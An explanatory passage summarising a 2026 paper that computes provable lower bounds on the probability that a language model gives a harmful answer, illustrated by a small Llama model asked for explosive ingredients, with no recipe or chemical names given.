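*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates only a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, which can prove that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. The method searches for harmful answers and adds up the exact probabilities of those it finds. The true probability is at least this sum, since the search may miss some harmful answers. In one experiment, the researchers asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive. Ordinary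 sampling found no harmful answer in about 1,000 tokens, so the 95% confidence interval for the probability ran from zero to about 5%. With the same number of tokens, the search proved that the probability was at least 4 in 10 million.

The proof works with any definition of harm that a program or person can apply to a text. In that experiment, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names, so the definition had the same weaknesses as any other list of forbidden words.
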